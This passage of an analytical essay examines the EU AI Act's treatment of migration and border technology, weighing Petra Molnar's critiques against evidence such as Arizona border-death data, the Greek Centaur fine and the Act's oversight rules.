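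Jones and Lanneau trace the secrecy partly to police lobbying. They obtained an internal document about the European Clearing Board, an informal group set up by senior police officers from the member states. According to the document, the group's lobbying led to "important changes" in the position of the Council, which represents national governments, including exceptions to the mandatory publication of police AI systems. Lobbyists have an interest in exaggerating their success, so the document is good evidence of what the police wanted but weaker evidence that they caused the result.

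The two authors call the outcome a "silicon curtain", but individuals can still learn some things that the public cannot. An authority that uses a listed system to make or support decisions about people must inform them. Police can delay or withhold this information, for example to protect an investigation. Secrecy is therefore greater in policing than in ordinary asylum or visa decisions, although border guards often do both jobs. Journalists and researchers cannot use the duty to inform to find out which countries use lie detectors, because it covers only the people subject to the decisions.

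Outsiders cannot read the closed section, so scrutiny depends largely on the supervisors who can. For migration systems, these are the data protection authorities. Jones and Lanneau cite a 2021 study in which 80 per cent of the national authorities lacked the money to do their existing work. Equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also request documents about a system. Under the Digital Omnibus, these requests go through the supervisory authority, which must respond without undue delay. Such requests could let a body with a reason to look for discrimination see some of the secret files.

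Jones and Lanneau object that providers of migration systems assess their own compliance, with no outside check. That is true, but the Act has the same rule for hiring, schooling and almost everything else on the high-risk list.

### Checking a match twice

Article 14(5) requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it. This duty covers only remote biometric identification, such as a camera that matches a face in a crowd with a database, though Brouwer, in Verfassungsblog, describes it as covering the output of every high-risk system. The duty never applied to visa scores or lie detectors, so migrants lose less from the exception than she implies.

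The exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but applies only if EU or national law treats the double check as disproportionate. Brouwer objects that the Act does not specify when the check would be disproportionate, and that the official explanation refers only to the "specificities" of these fields. One reason could be that a remote border post has only one guard on duty at night.

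But the Act makes the double check easy. Under the same recital, one of the two people can be the system's operator, the other can work for a different organisation, and an automatic log entry can be enough to record their checks. The guard could send the image to a colleague elsewhere. A false match with an alert in SIS could lead to a refusal at the border or an arrest, and a second look is a small burden by comparison. Where a law uses the exception, the general duty of human oversight still applies, but one person can satisfy it.

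## Why she thinks borders are under-regulated, and the objections

Molnar does not see the gaps in the AI Act as an oversight, and wrote in Just Security that it was "no accident" that stronger rules for migration technology had not arrived. She argues that states and companies use borders to test technology and that the market rewards them for it. In her account, migration politics then defeated the amendments, and lawmakers left out the people affected.

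### Laboratories, markets and politics

In *Why do Western governments delegate border control to AI more and more?* (Noubel 2023), Molnar said that new technology is increasingly tested at borders and in refugee camps. In the Texas Observer's *‘Tech Doesn’t Just Stay at the Border’*, she called the border a "perfect laboratory". Her best example is Elbit Systems, an Israeli company whose surveillance towers stand in Arizona. In *Petra Molnar on Migration in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Hendrix 2024), she said the company first tested its technology on Palestinians. In Europe, the iBorderCtrl lie detector was openly an experiment. These cases show that testing happens at borders, but not that it happens there because the law is weak. A case of a company moving a trial to a border because the rules were lighter there would be much better evidence, but Molnar does not cite one.

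Her robot dog example partly counts against her. She told Hendrix that the US Department of Homeland Security announced robot dogs for the Mexican border in 2022, and that New York's police followed a year later. But in *Ghost Sharks, Robo-Dogs, and the Theater of Border Technologies*, Molnar (2026) notes that New York was "re-introducing" its dogs, and that Honolulu had used them during the pandemic to take homeless people's temperatures until a public outcry ended the programme, so cities seem to have had them first. The example better supports the broader claim that authorities try out technology on people with little power to object.

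Molnar gave the Weizenbaum Institute an estimate of about $70 billion for spending on border technology, and Schmid and Mahlberg (2025) describe EU-funded projects that bring police, universities and companies together. This doesn't show that companies weakened the Act, and the lobbying document that Jones and Lanneau obtained concerned the police. Profit also can't fully explain why borders are under-regulated, because medical equipment is lucrative too, and Molnar herself contrasts its strict regulation with the treatment of borders. A more plausible explanation is that most asylum seekers, unlike patients, can't vote.

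The political explanation has the best support, because the European Parliament's proposals on emotion recognition at borders and on migration forecasting were dropped in negotiations with national governments. But the negotiators also dropped the proposed ban on emotion recognition in policing, so they may have been protecting police powers in general.

Her claim about exclusion is harder to test. She told Hendrix that when she asks rooms of technology workers who has been to a refugee camp, few have. That anecdote is about technology companies rather than the lawmakers who wrote the Act. Rights groups did have a voice, since they campaigned on the Act for years, though they mostly lost. A record of whom the legislators consulted would show whether migrants themselves were heard.

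### What she saw in Greece and Arizona

Molnar's most detailed story from Greece is about a Syrian teenager she calls Little Nasr, who had severe scoliosis and looked about seven. He had crossed from Turkey during the pandemic with a group of men, and they were running out of food and water. Counting on her Canadian passport to protect her, Molnar fetched him and took him to Athens. He later got asylum. About 48 hours after they arrived, she says, the authorities violently pushed back the rest of the group.

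This testimony is valuable because official records are unlikely to mention the pushback. It is weaker evidence about technology, since Molnar speaks of a "surveillance dragnet" but does not say how the authorities found the group. A drone, a foot patrol or a call from a villager would all be consistent with the account.

Her accounts of deaths have the same problem. In Arizona, Molnar visited the place where a young father she calls Mr Alvarado died, a few kilometres from a major highway. In Evros, on Greece's land border with Turkey, she visited the grave of Sumaya Mohammadi, a 28-year-old Afghan. Molnar writes that cameras, drones and sensor networks pushed Mohammadi into dangerous terrain, but gives no evidence of which route Mohammadi took or why.

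Molnar's fieldwork is better at establishing what a technology is like for the people subject to it. Negasi, an asylum seeker she met in a Brussels squat, told her how dehumanising he found fingerprinting and iris scans. Fieldwork can also show whether anyone uses a device. Search-and-rescue groups, for example, told her they had not seen robot dogs in the Sonoran desert. It cannot show how many people die because of surveillance, so she relies on the geographers Geoffrey Boyce and Samuel Chambers for that.

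### Deaths near the towers

Boyce and Chambers work mainly on southern Arizona. According to Undark (2021), they get their data on deaths from the Pima County medical examiner and their data on migrants' movements from No More Deaths, a humanitarian group that leaves water in the desert.

Boyce, Chambers and Launius (2019), in *Bodily Inertia and the Weaponization of the Sonoran Desert*, modelled the ruggedness of routes through one valley from variables such as slope and vegetation, and found that people crossed harder ground over time. Chambers, Boyce and colleagues (2021), in *Mortality, Surveillance and the Tertiary “Funnel Effect” on the U.S.-Mexico Border*, estimated the energy a person would need to cross each part of the terrain. They compared these estimates with changes in border infrastructure and the locations of deaths, and found a "significant correlation" between surveillance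 sites, routes and remains. Chambers's maps, described in Context's *Surveillance tech makes U.S.-Mexico border even deadlier*, show more bodies turning up in remote areas outside the range of the surveillance towers.

The numbers come from *Migrant Deaths in Southern Arizona* (Martínez, Reineke and colleagues, 2021), which Boyce and Chambers co-wrote. The report covers the remains of 3,356 people.

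| Fiscal years | Remains recovered per year, on average | Remains per 100,000 apprehensions, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1999 | 12 | 8 |
| 2000–2005 | 134 | 32 |
| 2006–2013 | 182 | 95 |
| 2014–2020 | 140 | 244 |

Molnar wrote in Just Security that Boyce and Chambers had documented a threefold increase in deaths as the "smart border" expanded. The death rate did roughly triple between the study's second period and its third, when the Border Patrol expanded its towers and checkpoints. But the number of bodies had nearly tripled earlier, from 70 in 2000 to 199 in 2005, and never exceeded 221 in a year afterwards. Her statement in August 2026 that deaths "rose sharply" after the towers arrived has the same weakness.

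The rate is also hard to interpret because it uses Border Patrol apprehensions to stand in for the number of people crossing. If agents caught a smaller share of crossers in later years, the rate would rise even if the journey had become no more dangerous. But after 2014 many Central Americans sought out officials to ask for asylum, which added apprehensions without adding long desert treks and so could have lowered the rate.

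Other policies changed in the same years. The United States began large-scale prosecutions for illegal entry, and *Border Walls and Death on the US–Mexico Border* (2024) reports a substantial increase in deaths in southern Arizona after the Secure Fence Act of 2006, which led to new walls. In *The corral apparatus*, Boyce and Chambers (2021) model walls, checkpoints and towers together, so the "meaningful relationship" they report with deaths applies to all three combined. The maps are also ambiguous, since people may die outside the towers' range because they are avoiding the towers or because agents reach those in trouble inside it.

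Martínez and colleagues explain that the Border Patrol's 1994 strategy was to close off urban crossings, with the expectation that migrants would then have to use more remote and dangerous ground. Together with the correlation, this makes it very likely that enforcement as a whole has caused deaths, and likely that towers contributed. None of these studies isolates the towers' share of the deaths. Doing so would require comparing places that got towers with similar places that did not, and independently counting the people crossing each.

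Molnar says the same effect operates in the Aegean and the Sahara, but does not cite a study. A model of slopes and vegetation is of little use at sea, where survival depends on the boat, the weather and whether anyone comes to help. Evros is a closer match, since people cross it on foot. Her newest European example is Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, where tens of thousands of people swam around the breakwaters in late July 2026 and at least 88 died. She points out that cameras, patrol boats and sensors monitored those waters. Fences on land may well have led people to go by sea. But in Arizona the bodies turn up outside the range of the surveillance towers, whereas these people died in full view, which raises the question of why nobody rescued them in time.

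### Can it fail and still kill?

Molnar told the Weizenbaum Institute in an interview that border technology often "doesn't actually work" and that it leads people to take deadlier routes. Both can be true, because technology can fail in different ways. A tower may detect people reliably but not stop them from coming, which is what she means when she says deterrence fails. A lie detector, by contrast, may fail at detection itself. Equipment that doesn't work can still change people's routes, since they may avoid a broken camera if they think it is on.

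The two claims are harder to reconcile when she describes border technology as theatre. Her examples are planned virtual reality glasses for Greek guards and the robot dogs, which by her own account do not seem to be in wide use. Her argument that technology pushes people into deserts, where they die, depends on equipment that is already in place, such as towers and drones. She does not always say whether she means this equipment or devices that have mainly been publicised.

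Her claim that surveillance doesn't deter people is also less secure than she suggests. Apprehensions in the Border Patrol's Tucson sector fell from 439,079 in 2005 to 120,939 in 2013, while the surveillance towers were being expanded. Economic changes may explain much of that fall, but if surveillance deterred even some people, governments can claim a benefit. Molnar would then have to argue that the benefit does not justify the deaths, which is a stronger position than denying any benefit.

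### The law that already applies

A lawyer for a migration ministry would object to the word "unregulated". EU data protection law already requires a ministry to assess high-risk processing of personal data before it starts. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects privacy, the right to asylum and the right to an effective remedy. Refugee law forbids returning people to persecution, whatever technology was used to detect them. *Ligue des droits humains* already limits the automated screening of air passengers.

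A case in Greece tested this objection. The Greek migration ministry introduced two systems in its island camps: Centaur, which includes software that analyses behaviour, and Hyperion, which uses fingerprints to control who enters and leaves. The Hellenic Data Protection Authority learned of Centaur at the end of 2021. Civil society groups asked it to investigate, and a European Parliament committee asked it for information. The authority fined the ministry €175,000 in a decision that the EDPB (the board of EU data protection authorities) dates to 2 April 2024.

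Most of the fine, €100,000, was for failing to do a proper impact assessment before buying and introducing the systems, according to EDRi's *Greek Ministry of Asylum and Migration face a record-breaking €175,000 fine*. The authority called the assessments it saw "substantially incomplete". Eleftherios Chelioudakis of the digital rights group Homo Digitalis told Computer Weekly that no Greek public body had received a larger fine under the EU's data protection regulation.

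The decision disproves the claim that border technology is unregulated. A regulator used a general law to investigate and penalise a migration ministry over its surveillance, years before the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. But the decision took more than two years, and the ministry introduced the systems in the meantime. The main breach was procedural, so a ministry that does its assessment properly may still be able to run much the same cameras.

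Molnar replies that rights are of little use to people who cannot find out what happened to them. She told Computer Weekly that technology makes opaque border decisions even harder to hold to account, and told Hendrix that an official who relies on an algorithm can avoid taking responsibility for the decision. In both examples, it took organisations to enforce the law. Rights groups pressed for the Greek investigation, and the Belgian group Ligue des droits humains brought the case that bears its name. Brownsword and DiMatteo (2025) add in *Technology’s Self-Governance* that the EU increasingly manages its borders by means other than law, and they call the AI Act excessively complex and opaque.

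Her reply is good, but it makes her complaint more about people being unable to enforce the rules that protect them than about a lack of rules. New duties under the AI Act could fail in the same way, so her reply supports opening the non-public part of the register more than it supports lengthening the high-risk list.

### Would other countries follow?

Molnar also expects a weak Act to do harm outside Europe. She asked the Weizenbaum Institute why the United States or Canada would regulate if the EU did not set a strong precedent. In Just Security, she wrote that the Act had emboldened the US government to do as little as possible, and noted that President Biden's executive order on AI had no framework for border technology. But Biden issued that order before the EU reached its deal on the Act. Molnar told Hendrix that the Obama and Biden administrations had vastly expanded the smart border.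 Obama left office four years before the Commission proposed the Act.

EU rules usually spread because companies prefer to make one product for every market. This works poorly for border surveillance, where the customer is a government that sets its own specifications and answers to its own voters. A strict European law would still give campaigners elsewhere a model to cite, but that effect is much smaller than the one Molnar expects.

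### Her remedies

In Just Security, Molnar called for a moratorium on violent border technologies and "red lines" against military-grade technology, polygraphs and predictive analytics for interceptions. She cited a 2023 study she wrote with the law professor Lorna McGregor for the University of Essex and the UN human rights office. In it, they proposed a moratorium on the highest-risk technologies, including border surveillance, because surveillance pushes people into dangerous terrain and can assist pushbacks. Their proposal went well beyond her coalition's 2022 demand to list border surveillance as high-risk.

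A moratorium usually lasts until someone meets a condition. A lie detector's developer could, in principle, meet one by proving that it was accurate. Such a condition is harder to imagine for surveillance towers, because a better tower gives people more reason to go around it, so a moratorium on towers may amount to a ban.

Molnar also wants people on the move "in the driver's seat". The Migration and Technology Monitor, a group she co-founded, supports projects that migrants design themselves, including chatbots for refugees and an online archive of people's own stories. For the AI Act, this could mean requiring authorities to consult migrants' organisations when they assess a system's effect on fundamental rights. She supports some uses of AI, and suggests using it to audit immigration judges or identify racist border guards. A tool for identifying racist guards would probably itself be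 high-risk under the Act's rules on monitoring workers.

In her August 2026 article, she also argues that governments should make procurement transparent and end the trade secret protection that lets vendors hide their error rates. Both measures would have helped outsiders check iBorderCtrl, where the companies' commercial interests limited what the EU had to disclose.

### *Border Necrotechnics*

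The same article presents these measures as "just the start". It introduces the thesis of her second book, in which "border necrotechnics" means the combination of automated systems, databases and surveillance that states and companies use to decide whose lives are "killable, deportable, or indefinitely surveilled". The idea builds on the philosopher Achille Mbembe's necropolitics, a sovereign's power to expose some populations to death. Molnar argues that this power used to require a visible decision, whereas now a database flags someone as a risk, a sensor diverts them into the desert, and no official appears to have killed anyone. She traces the system to colonial rule and considers racial hierarchy its organising principle.

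She faults policy debates in Washington and Brussels for focusing on risk assessments, proportionality, safeguards and bias audits instead of migrants' deaths. She calls these deaths "the system actually working as designed". Boyce and Chambers partly support this. They document that US officials meant to funnel migrants onto harder routes, but stress that the ultimate aim was to change people's behaviour, not to kill them. For Arizona, then, the evidence is that officials deliberately diverted migrants and accepted a danger they could foresee. Molnar's article cites no comparable strategy document for the EU.

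Her criticism of safeguards is right about some technologies but not others. People will still walk around a surveillance tower that meets every high-risk duty, with good training data, few false alarms and an attentive operator, and a bias audit would find nothing wrong. But the harm from a visa score is an unfair decision, which safeguards can catch. Her 2026 argument therefore strengthens the coalition's call for bans but undermines its request to list border surveillance as high-risk. It gives no good reason to drop safeguards for visa and asylum decisions.

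Molnar still sees "at least some pathways to change" through policy, but says that reform will ultimately fail unless it confronts the logic of border control. This is only partly a change of mind, since her 2022 article with Chander had already called for abolition alongside amendments. Her *Ghost Sharks* article warns that rules aimed at the most dramatic devices leave quieter ones, such as visa algorithms, in place. By that standard, a ban on border lie detectors, one of her oldest demands, would be worthwhile but would change little. Fathallah similarly criticises the mass collection of migrants' data on which border AI depends, while still recommending changes to the Act's risk categories. Sander (2026) is more hopeful about working within the law, and finds "footholds" in EU regulations for resisting the dominant idea of security.

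She also argues in the article that migration from formerly colonised countries is a form of reparation. On that view, border technology helps the EU withhold what those migrants are owed. No amendment to the AI Act could meet that objection, because the Act assumes that the EU has the right to control its borders. Her narrower proposals do not depend on this argument, since a legislator who believes in strict immigration control can still think that vendors should have to disclose how often their software is wrong.
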